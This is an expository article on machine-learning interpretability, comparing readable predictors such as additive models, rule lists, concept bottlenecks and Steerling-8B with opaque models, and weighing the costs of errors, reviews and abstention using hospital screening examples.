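| Width of shadow | 9 mm | +1.2 |
| Edge of shadow | Ragged | +0.9 |
| Density of shadow | Slightly high | +0.3 |
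| Age | 34 | −2.4 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

A score of −1.0 gives a 27% chance of a tumour. Without the age term, the score would be +1.4 and the chance 80%. Everything about the shadow pointed towards a tumour, but the patient's age outweighed it.

The developer plots the age curve and sees it drop from −0.6 for patients in their forties to −2.4 for those under 40. Some of that drop is probably right, because tumours are rarer in young people. But the training data contain few young patients, so the size of the drop is doubtful. The lasting fix is to collect more scans from young patients and refit the curve. A quick fix is to use −0.6 for everyone under 50, which raises this patient's score to +0.8 and her predicted chance of a tumour to 69%.

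The quick repair still has to be tested on other patients whose outcomes are known, because the table of terms shows which term produced the wrong answer but not whether that term is itself wrong. Suppose the hospital has confirmed diagnoses for 400 patients under 40, of whom 20 had tumours. The old curve misses 12 tumours and raises 5 false alarms. The new one misses 5 and raises 19. That is 7 fewer missed tumours but 14 more false alarms, so the change is worth making only if a missed tumour is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

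The developer can also see from a curve whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some feature attributions do not determine this.

When features are correlated, as blur and scanner age are, equally accurate additive models can attribute different effects to them, so the curves don't show which feature matters in the world. Additive models also miss combinations of features. For example, separate curves for edge and density can't show that a ragged edge signals a tumour only in dense tissue. The developer can add a term for the pair, but readers then have to interpret a surface instead of a curve.

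### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the answer. A short one for the same scans might be:

1. If the shadow is narrower than 4 mm, answer "no tumour".
2. Otherwise, if its edge is ragged, answer "tumour".
3. Otherwise, if the shadow is dense and the patient is over 60, answer "tumour".
4. Otherwise, answer "no tumour".

For a ragged tumour 3.8 mm wide, rule 1 gives the wrong answer and rule 2 is never applied. Exactly one rule causes each mistake, which makes a rule list even easier to diagnose than an additive model. But the effects of a repair are harder to contain, because any change to one rule alters which patients reach the rules below it. Moving rule 2 to the top would catch this tumour, but it would also cause a false alarm for every small ragged scar.

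Neither design works well on raw images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning and a curve for it would explain nothing.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model gets around this by splitting the predictor in two. A neural network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "ragged edge", and a simple second part computes the answer from those estimates alone. The second part is usually linear, so it works like a small additive model. For example:

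score = −2.0 + 2.0 × ragged edge + 1.5 × dense centre − 1.0 × old scar

Suppose the network detects only the dense centre. The score is −0.5, the chance of a tumour is 38%, and the model answers "no tumour". A doctor looks at the scan, sees a ragged edge and changes that concept from 0 to 1. The second part runs again, and the score rises to 1.5 and the chance to 82%. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same kind of correction with a sparrow. A model had failed to detect the bird's striped chest and named the wrong species, and switching that concept on corrected the answer.

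The doctor's correction fixes one answer. A developer who collects many such corrections can see which concept the network most often gets wrong and label more examples of it. If doctors agree with the network on every concept and the answer is still wrong, either the weights are wrong or the list lacks a concept that matters. A low confidence score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The bottleneck doesn't show why the network failed to detect the ragged edge, though, because the part that detects concepts is as opaque as any other network.

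The concepts can also encode more than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but a reader who sees only the label "sports" gets an incomplete explanation of the model's output.

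Leakage can arise when a developer trains both parts together, because the concept estimates are then adjusted to improve the answer as well as to match their labels. Suppose a cancer clinic's scans get about 0.9 for "ragged edge" and a general hospital's get 0.7, even when the edges look the same. This may improve accuracy, because the clinic's patients have more tumours. But "ragged edge" now partly means "from the clinic", so a doctor who corrects 0.7 to 1 also makes the patient look more like a clinic patient. If the developer trains the second part separately, on the concept labels instead of the network's estimates, the estimates are adjusted only to match their labels.

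The concept labels may be wrong. Bogani and colleagues used a well-known set of bird photographs whose labels apply to whole species, so a bird seen from behind can be labeled "striped chest" although its chest isn't visible. Many developers now get labels from language models to avoid the cost of expert annotation. Li and Huai (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that existing methods ignore how uncertain such labels are. Their method estimates this uncertainty and accounts for it during training.

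### Prototype networks

The classifiers that Artelt and colleagues studied store typical examples of each class and compare a new case with them. A prototype network does the same with parts of images. It might label a new scan "scar" because a shadow in it has a similarity of 0.8 to a stored scar and only 0.5 to a stored tumour.

This would help with the rare tumour in the earlier example, which the screening predictor confuses with scar tissue. A specialist who sees the new shadow beside the stored scar might notice at once that the match is bad, even if the model's confidence was high. If none of the stored tumours is of the rare type, the developer can add one and test the network again.

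The comparison is only as readable as the measure of similarity, which usually comes from a neural network. Two shadows may count as similar because of their shape, or because both scans are dark. The specialist sees the matched pair but not the reason for the match. The developer can check whether darkness explains the match by brightening one scan and recomputing the similarity.

Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 design that builds each prediction from a small mixture of prototypes. Each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples, so a developer investigating a wrong prediction can directly look up the training data behind it. This lookup is about 500 times faster than estimating the influence of training examples afterwards.

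### Concept bottlenecks for text

Developers have tried to extend the bottleneck to language models, where the answer is text and the useful concepts number in the thousands. Text Bottleneck Models, an early design for classifying text, use GPT-4 to label each text with concepts and then apply a linear predictor to the labels. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that the method depends entirely on GPT-4 to define and assign the concepts. People can inspect the linear predictor's calculations, but most of the interpretation of the text happens inside GPT-4, which is opaque.

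*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) puts the concept layer inside the language model, for both generating and classifying text. The classifier handled datasets of more than 500,000 texts and was as accurate as an ordinary counterpart. *Concept Layers* argues that this design still takes its concepts from an outside language model, has to be built separately for each task, and makes only the last layer readable.

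*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead places concept layers at several depths. The model learns these concepts without a list from the developer, which saves labelling, but someone then has to work out what each concept means, as with a sparse autoencoder.

### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words within a block of text instead of always writing from left to right. Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, after an automatic system had labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". For each token, the model computes its output as follows:

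1. An ordinary network turns the surrounding text into a list of numbers, h.
2. One small network estimates how strongly each named concept is present, and another does the same for about 100,000 concepts without names.
3. The model keeps the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones. Each has its own learned list of numbers, and the model adds these up, weighted by strength, to get totals k for the named concepts and u for the unnamed ones.
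4. Whatever is left of h becomes the residual, ε = h − k − u.
5. The last layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token is the sum of a part from k, a part from u and a part from ε.

Guide Labs emphasises that this split is exact. That is true, but it would be true of any concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Even random concepts would give an exact split, with nearly everything in the residual. The split's usefulness depends on how little the residual contributes and whether the concepts are named correctly.

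The evidence on the first point is good. In the final version, the concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that removing the residual made little difference on several standard tests. However, the 89% includes both named and unnamed concepts, and nobody can yet read an unnamed concept's contribution as a reason.

People can name some of the unnamed concepts by looking at the words each one promotes most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) found one for British spelling and another for "you" in six languages. On a coherence scale from 0 to 1, most of these concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for concepts named from the start.

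Madsen and colleagues tested the names with human annotators, who saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In other ratings, covering 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These results show that the names suit the text the concepts came from, but they can't rule out leakage, because annotators did not examine what the corresponding variables inside Steerling-8B encode. Early in training, the developers replaced many of the model's concept estimates with the labelled values to discourage leakage, but phased this out so that the model could work without labels.

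The next table compares Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size by their average percentage scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, before and after training to follow instructions. The two score columns use different sets of tests. The compute figures are relative to Steerling-8B and come from a summary with the same title as the technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

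| Model | Training compute | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B is within about 10% of the other models on average and ahead of those with comparable compute. It is ahead of Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but not LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model. After instruction training, Steerling-8B's average is about a quarter below that of the other models.

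The models also differ in their data and training, so these gaps don't isolate how much performance is lost by making a model readable. To measure that loss, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, using amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. They found a small gap in how well the models predicted text, and it did not grow with scale. This is the most encouraging result in the report, though nobody has trained a version of Steerling-8B without the concept layer to confirm it at full size.

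The main benefit for someone with a wrong answer is that they can correct it without retraining the model. In an example from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the model responds to a prompt with instructions for making explosives. The user finds the concepts that contributed most to the response and suppresses them. This kind of edit can have side effects. When the developers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely, because the concept had been making them less likely. The developers now lower the probabilities of only the words that a concept promotes.

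The concepts mostly describe what a text is about, which limits what they can reveal about mistakes in reasoning. When the model does a sum, a concept like "arithmetic" would probably be strong whether the answer was right or wrong. With up to 160 concepts per token, a 100-token answer can also have 16,000 contributions, which is a lot to read, so the software adds them up over passages and lists the largest. The network that produces h in the first step remains opaque, and Guide Labs calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

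### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the inner steps readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the models' weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a person to trace.

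The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and connections, that could do the task when they froze every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One unit detected that a quotation mark had opened, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later step copied that type to the end of the text.

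Their study of a bracket-counting circuit is the best example of what a readable predictor can offer. The task was to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over all the text so far, and output two closing brackets if the average was high enough.

Anyone who understands this method can predict how it will fail. Suppose the model closes both lists when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so it correctly closes both. Two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause this mistake. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, making the model close two lists when only one was open. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

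This interpretation passes Lee and colleagues' test of predicting new failures. A confidence estimator trained on a record of mistakes would have needed examples of failures on long lists to learn the pattern.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They say that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They explained only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) suggests that researchers could do some of this work one weight at a time. It found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

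Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark changed too. This method might eventually help explain models already in use, but they call the results preliminary.

### Explanations that change at a boundary

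Some predictors are readable because they consist of linear segments, each with its own simple formula for the cases that fall in it. Small neural networks of this kind are popular for predicting whether borrowers will repay loans. Breeden (2025), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, calls their explainability illusory near the boundaries between segments.

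Suppose a risk score rises by 1 point per unit of debt below some level and by 4 points per unit above it. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of that level get almost the same score, but the stated importance of debt differs fourfold. Breeden argues that forecasts are also uncertain near such boundaries, so a lender should check the uncertainty first and ask for an explanation only if the forecast is usable.

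He tested this on artificial functions, including one with three inputs whose slopes change at zero. The instability of the explanations and the uncertainty of the forecasts both peaked near the boundaries, and across the three-input function their correlation was 0.99.

The instability is real, but this correlation is weak evidence that the forecasts are wrong there. Breeden measured uncertainty by how badly a straight line fits the model's own outputs around a case, so a bend in the function raises both the uncertainty and the instability. He did not compare any forecast with an actual outcome. If the true risk also bends at that level of debt, the forecast could be very accurate. His other measure of uncertainty, the spread of outputs after small changes to the inputs, depends mainly on how steep the function is. By that measure, a steep straight line is uncertain everywhere, although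 its explanation never changes. The two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.15.

A lender can still use the warning. For an applicant near a boundary, the honest explanation includes the formulas on both sides.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

A doctor has to notice an error in a readable model before she can correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants got predictions from models that behaved identically and differed only in the number of features and whether people could see how the model worked.

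People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The newer experiments by Bogani and colleagues are more favourable. In two studies, 705 people classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or sparrows as one of two species. Some had help from a concept bottleneck model, which was right on 80% of the items they saw. The researchers limited the model to six concepts to keep it manageable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

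| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts never gave a significant overall advantage over seeing the answer alone. It did help on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. On birds that the model got wrong, the groups did not differ significantly.

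When people could change the concepts, they mostly changed ones the model had got wrong. In the bird study, they altered 33% of those and 5% of the concepts it had got right. Their accuracy was 88% on birds where they changed something and 79% on the rest. But in both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving them out raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. The people who did make changes may have been more motivated, although leaving out the others made no such difference for emails.

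The bird study was also a favourable test, because the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. A hospital could expect similar results only for concepts its doctors can verify on the scan.

### Thin and noisy data

A readable model can present a term based on a few dozen patients in the same way as one based on thousands. Suppose 1 of 40 patients scanned on a new machine has a tumour, as do 100 of 4,000 scanned on an old one. The rate is 2.5% in both groups, so an additive model could give both machines the same term. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 3% for the old machine and about 0.1% to 13% for the new one. To show this difference, the developer has to add an interval to each curve or print the number of training cases beside each rule.

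Good calibration helps with noisy cases, but the model may give no sign that a case is unfamiliar. Given a scan of the wrong part of the body, a concept bottleneck model will still estimate "ragged edge" and "dense centre" and compute an answer from them, with every step readable.

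## Weighing the costs and combining the two routes

A readable predictor lets its builders find and repair its mistakes, but it may make more mistakes to begin with than an opaque network. The case for building a readable predictor therefore depends on how much accuracy a developer gives up for readability. The best-known argument on this question is that, for many important decisions, developers don't have to give up any accuracy.

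### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions such as diagnosis, bail and parole, instead of explaining opaque ones. Her first objection is that any explanation simpler than the opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model on every case, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the opaque one. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are.

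Even an explanation that predicts a model's answers well may give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a simple model could use race to imitate a score that doesn't use it.

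This logic holds for explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but a narrower explanation can be exactly true. For example, the statement "a shadow two millimetres wider would have changed this answer" makes no claim about other scans, and anyone who can run the predictor can check it.

Rudin's practical objections apply more directly to an explained confidence estimator. A developer must troubleshoot two models instead of one. Users also can't easily combine an opaque score with what else they know. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. Similarly, a doctor who sees "65% confident" can't tell from that figure whether the predictor used the patient's earlier biopsy.

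Her claim about accuracy mainly concerns data whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. With such data, she finds that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. One learning algorithm produced a rule list that predicts a new arrest for only three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- people with more than three prior offences

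On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

An interpretable model can also become more accurate over time. Rudin worked with a team predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, and the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

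### Many equally accurate models

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Suppose a hospital tests its models on 2,000 patients and the best is right on 90% of them. Chance could move that figure by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, so the hospital can't tell which model is best. Rudin calls the collection of models that are about equally good the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

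The word "probably" is needed because a large collection could consist entirely of unreadable networks. Rudin presents the idea as a theory that would explain her experience, and says finding the readable model can be computationally hard.

Developers can check with little effort whether searching for a simple model is worthwhile. In the statistics blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, Jessica quotes a colleague's advice to fit several different kinds of model to the same data. If many of them tie for the best performance, a simple model that nobody has tried may match them. One reader replied that he had been using large collections of decision trees to predict which electricity poles would cause fires, then tried logistic regression for fun and found it just as accurate.

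### The objection from images and language

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has observed that people can't say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2. If no one can put the relevant features into words, a model restricted to named features will miss some of them. Elton similarly doubts that any short list of rules could match a large network.

The colleague quoted by Jessica replies that a model is an abstraction built by people, who can hope to understand it even if they can't understand their own perception. This is a good reason to want readable models of images, but it doesn't show that accurate ones exist. Rudin's evidence is that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, but the prototype networks are only partly readable.

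For language, the price in computing power is still high at the most readable end, as Gao and colleagues found with their sparse models.

### Recent evidence on tables

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US health survey of 442,067 people to compare ten models for identifying respondents who had had a heart attack. The main readable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds a curve for each feature from many small decision trees and adds terms for some pairs of features.

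| Model | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Pretrained network for tables | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | Boosted decision trees | 0.8439 |
| EBM | Additive model | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | Linear model | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 | Pretrained network for tables | 0.8395 |

The researchers decided in advance that an AUROC gap of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM was within that margin of every alternative. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05. Both tend to follow from heart disease, so a model that uses them is partly reproducing a diagnosis doctors have already made.

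The readable model was also easy to edit. At the screening threshold, it detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Editing its terms involving sex and adjusting each group's baseline reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. In this case, readability made the repair easier to inspect but not more effective, since setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap of an opaque model, XGBoost, from 12.7 points to 1.1.

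Because the EBM's workings are known, Bin Tareaf and colleagues could also use it to check post-hoc explanations. When they applied LIME to it, the ten features LIME ranked highest included only about six of the EBM's true top ten.

Results from many datasets favour opaque models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, uses Elo ratings, in which a higher rating means more wins in direct comparisons. After tuning, the EBM had a rating of 1,292 and the best neural network had 1,569, which implies that the network would beat the EBM in about 83% of comparisons. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's.

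The gap has probably widened since. In 2025, the best method's error was on average 7.6% lower than a tuned CatBoost ensemble's. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the difference was 16.1%, because newer pretrained networks had overtaken CatBoost. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, which outperformed its predecessor by 115 Elo points but ranked only 11th of 99 methods.

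A model can win on most datasets and still be only slightly better on average. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared an opaque pretrained network with XGBoost on 49 datasets, and the network's average score was 0.854 against XGBoost's 0.828. The heart-attack survey may be a task on which no method can do much better than logistic regression. These results therefore don't refute Rudin's claim that the trade-off isn't necessary, but a developer can't assume that an interpretable model will do as well as an opaque one on a particular table.

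Some accurate additive models are also hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the terms for pairs of features can have such irregular shapes that an expert can't check them against what is known in the field. Leaving the pairs out makes a model simpler but can increase its error. In bicycle rentals, for example, demand at eight in the morning may depend on whether it is a working day. On a bicycle-rental dataset, the EBM's error was 99.8 without pairs and 49.4 with them. Koike's alternative, which adds up 15 terms with simple, smooth shapes, had an error of 66.0.

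### How far named concepts can go in skin images

For images, the main question is whether concepts that people can name contain enough information for the diagnosis. In *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026) answered this question for Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 magnified skin images, each labeled for seven visual criteria from a melanoma checklist.

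1. The labels form 305 different combinations.
2. In 255 of these, every image has the same diagnosis, melanoma or not. They cover 705 images, and a model could get all of them right.
3. The other 50 combinations, covering 306 images, each include both diagnoses. A model that receives only the labels must give the same answer to every image with the same combination, so it can do no better than choose the more common diagnosis. That gives 226 right answers.
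4. The highest possible accuracy is (705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%.

The limit applies to concept bottleneck models that pass on a definite value for each concept. A model that passes on probabilities could exceed the limit, but only through leakage.

Nápoles and colleagues did not test an opaque network on the same images, so this ceiling doesn't show that one would do better. The ceiling may also come partly from bad labels. Two images with conflicting diagnoses have the same recorded type of blood vessel, but the researchers think the vessels in the melanoma look different. If so, relabelling or adding a concept could raise the ceiling. But 92.1% is a high estimate for new patients, because a combination that occurs only once in the dataset can't conflict with anything, even if the next patient who has it gets a different diagnosis.

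Errors in detecting the concepts are a further problem. Nápoles and colleagues removed all 306 conflicting images before training their models, which raised the accuracy ceiling to 100%. The best model was right on 90% of test images, and its concept estimates were right 70% of the time. That 90% is not much higher than the score from always answering "not melanoma", which would be right for about 84% of the filtered dataset. The filter had also removed 136 of the 252 melanomas.

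The highest accuracy a model can reach using only concepts falls as the categories become finer. *DermKG* (2026) estimates that such a model could be right at most 77.6% of the time when sorting skin conditions into nine categories, and at most 38.9% of the time when choosing among 113 diseases.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports more optimistic results. Its concept bottlenecks matched an opaque network on most of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on a skin-lesion dataset. But the method chooses its own concepts without expert labels, which may weaken the reason for using a bottleneck. In tests of other models on Derm7pt, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that correcting concepts labelled by clinicians raised accuracy, while correcting automatically generated ones lowered it. A doctor can't safely fix a mistake by correcting a concept if the correction makes the answer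 worse.

Expert labels have faults too. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, examined a widely used set of skin concepts. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators had recorded redness were about one-sixth as high for dark skin as for light skin. A concept model trained on the labels reproduced this pattern on new images. Its reasoning would be readable but systematically less reliable for some patients.

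### What errors and reviews cost

A developer can compare the two routes by putting a price on errors and reviews. Suppose each error that remains in the screening hospital's results costs 100 units and each review by a doctor costs 5:

total cost = 100 × remaining errors + 5 × reviews

The opaque predictor gets 1,000 of 10,000 scans wrong. Suppose an interpretable predictor gets 1,200 wrong, and its confidence estimator, like the opaque predictor's, flags 2,000 scans and catches 70% of the errors.

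| | Opaque predictor | Interpretable predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Errors among flagged scans | 700 | 840 |
| Errors left if doctors fix every flagged error | 300 | 360 |
| Total cost | 40,000 | 46,000 |
| Errors left if doctors fix 60% of flagged errors | 580 | 696 |
| Total cost | 68,000 | 79,600 |

The interpretable predictor starts out worse in both cases. It catches up if reading it lets its builders remove 200 errors, leaving it with 1,000, the same number as the opaque predictor. This break-even point doesn't depend on the doctors' skill, as long as they are equally skilled on both routes. Less skilled review widens the initial gap, but it also raises the value of removing each error from 30 units to 58.

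These averages assume that the builders remove flagged and unflagged errors in proportion to how often each occurs. If doctors fix every flagged error anyway, removing one from the predictor saves nothing, while removing an unflagged error saves 100 units. Removing 60 unflagged errors would then close the gap of 6,000. The interpretable route is therefore most useful when people reading the model can find mistakes that its confidence estimator misses.

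The opaque predictor can improve too. If explaining the confidence estimator helps developers remove 50 errors from it, they must remove 250 from the interpretable predictor to match it.

Readable answers could also help doctors fix more of the flagged errors. If doctors fix 60% of them with the opaque predictor, they would need to fix about 74% with the interpretable one for the costs to be equal. A gain of that size is possible but not dependable. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, seeing concepts had an effect of about that size on emails that the model got wrong, but no significant effect on birds.

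The costs also determine which scans are worth reviewing. If doctors fix every error they see, a 5-unit review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%. Only 3.75% of the opaque predictor's unflagged answers are wrong, so reviewing all of them would cost more than it saves. If an error cost more than about 133 units, the hospital should review every scan, and the confidence estimator would no longer save any work.

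### An interpretable predictor that abstains

The two routes can also be combined in a readable predictor that withholds doubtful answers and gives an exact reason whenever it does so. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* does this for linear models. The model answers "yes" if its score is above an upper threshold, "no" if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. The explanation is the smallest set of feature values that guarantees an abstention.

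Here is an invented example with three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and thresholds of −0.8 and 0.8:

score = −2.8 + 3 × raggedness + 2 × width + 0.6 × density

A patient with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 has a score of 0.2, so the model abstains. To find the reason, the method fixes some features at the patient's values and lets the others vary:

| Fixed features | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Abstention guaranteed? |
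|---|---|---|---|
| Raggedness | −1.3 | 1.3 | No |
| Width | −1.6 | 2.0 | No |
| Density | −2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Raggedness and width | −0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |

No single feature is enough, so the smallest explanation is the half-ragged edge and the middling width together. A doctor learns from this that measuring the density more accurately would not make the model answer.

Checking every combination would take too long with many features, so the method turns the search into an optimisation problem. Such problems can take very long to solve in the worst case, but on nine datasets with up to 60 features, explaining an abstention took less than 6 milliseconds on average. On images with 784 pixels, it took 167 milliseconds.

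Abstaining worked well on a heart disease dataset. When the model had to answer for all 90 test patients, it was wrong on 13. When it could abstain, it withheld 38 answers and was wrong on 2 of the other 52. At the hospital's prices, this reduces the cost from 1,300 units to 390 if doctors correct every error among the withheld cases. On a diabetes dataset, abstention raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.0%, and on sonar data the model withheld 71% of its answers.

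A model can abstain more often for some groups than for others. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had the EBM withhold an answer when it could not rule out either possibility. It withheld answers for 3.5% of people aged 18 to 39 and 58.6% of those aged 60 or over, and 44% of the answers it did give for the older group were wrong. Making the method equally reliable for every age group raised the share of withheld answers in the older group to 71.2%. Doctors would then have to review most of these patients, who are at the highest risk, so the hospital should budget for those reviews.

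Concept-based models can also abstain on individual concepts. *ReCAP* (2026) obtains concepts one at a time and accounts for concept detectors that may be wrong or give no answer. This made its explanations shorter and much more reliable without lowering accuracy. *ReCAP* recommends grading explanations separately from diagnoses, because a model can reach the right diagnosis from wrong concepts.

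### A readable model for the easy cases

When a readable model abstains on a scan, the scan can go to an opaque model before it goes to a doctor. Suppose the opaque screening predictor makes 120 errors on the 6,000 easiest scans and 880 on the other 4,000. If a readable model also makes 120 errors on the easiest scans, the hospital can use it for those scans without adding errors, and 60% of patients will get an answer that a doctor can trace.

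The weakness of this design is that the hard cases are often the ones people most want explained. Another reader of Jessica's post made this objection to a method that teaches a simple model to ignore difficult examples. The problem could be serious on Derm7pt. If the readable model sent every image with a conflicting combination of concepts to the opaque model, most images would still get a readable answer, but the opaque model would receive 54% of the melanomas, compared with 22% of the other images.

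Such a system also needs a check on the scans that the readable model handles alone. When that model is confident but wrong, the scan never reaches the opaque model, so the hospital should compare the two models' answers on a random sample of easy scans and have a doctor read the ones where they disagree.

### A readable error classifier on an opaque predictor

If the hospital needs the opaque network's accuracy, it can still make the confidence estimator readable by training a rule list or additive model to predict the network's errors from named features such as image sharpness, scanner age and patient age. This model would give exact reasons for each flag, which avoids Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations of the estimator.

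An additive error classifier may lose little accuracy if its inputs are named features, because it is then predicting from a table. But it will miss errors that depend on details of the image. Suppose this readable classifier flags the same number of scans as the more accurate estimator but catches only 650 errors instead of 700. If doctors fix every flagged error, the total cost rises from 40,000 units to 45,000. The readable classifier is then worth using for flagging only if its reasons help developers remove about 143 of the predictor's 1,000 errors. Otherwise the hospital should flag scans with the more accurate estimator and use the readable classifier to look for patterns.

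### Choosing a design

1. Start with the person who must act. A doctor who only has to decide whether to reread a scan needs a well-tested confidence score, and either kind of predictor can have one. A person who must justify an answer or appeal against it needs to know its basis, which an explained confidence estimator can't supply. A developer who must repair the predictor needs access to it as well as an explanation.

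2. Check what access you have. With a sealed product, the choice is limited to a confidence score, an error classifier trained on confirmed outcomes, or a different product. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing opaque models should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital can make such a report a condition of purchase.

3. Test the task. For data in named columns, decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy would matter, then compare an additive model and a rule list with the best opaque models. If the loss is smaller than that, use the readable model, after checking that experts can in fact read it. For images, label a few hundred cases with the proposed concepts and count how often the same combination leads to different diagnoses, as Nápoles and colleagues did. A low ceiling rules out a pure concept model before anyone pays to train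 it.

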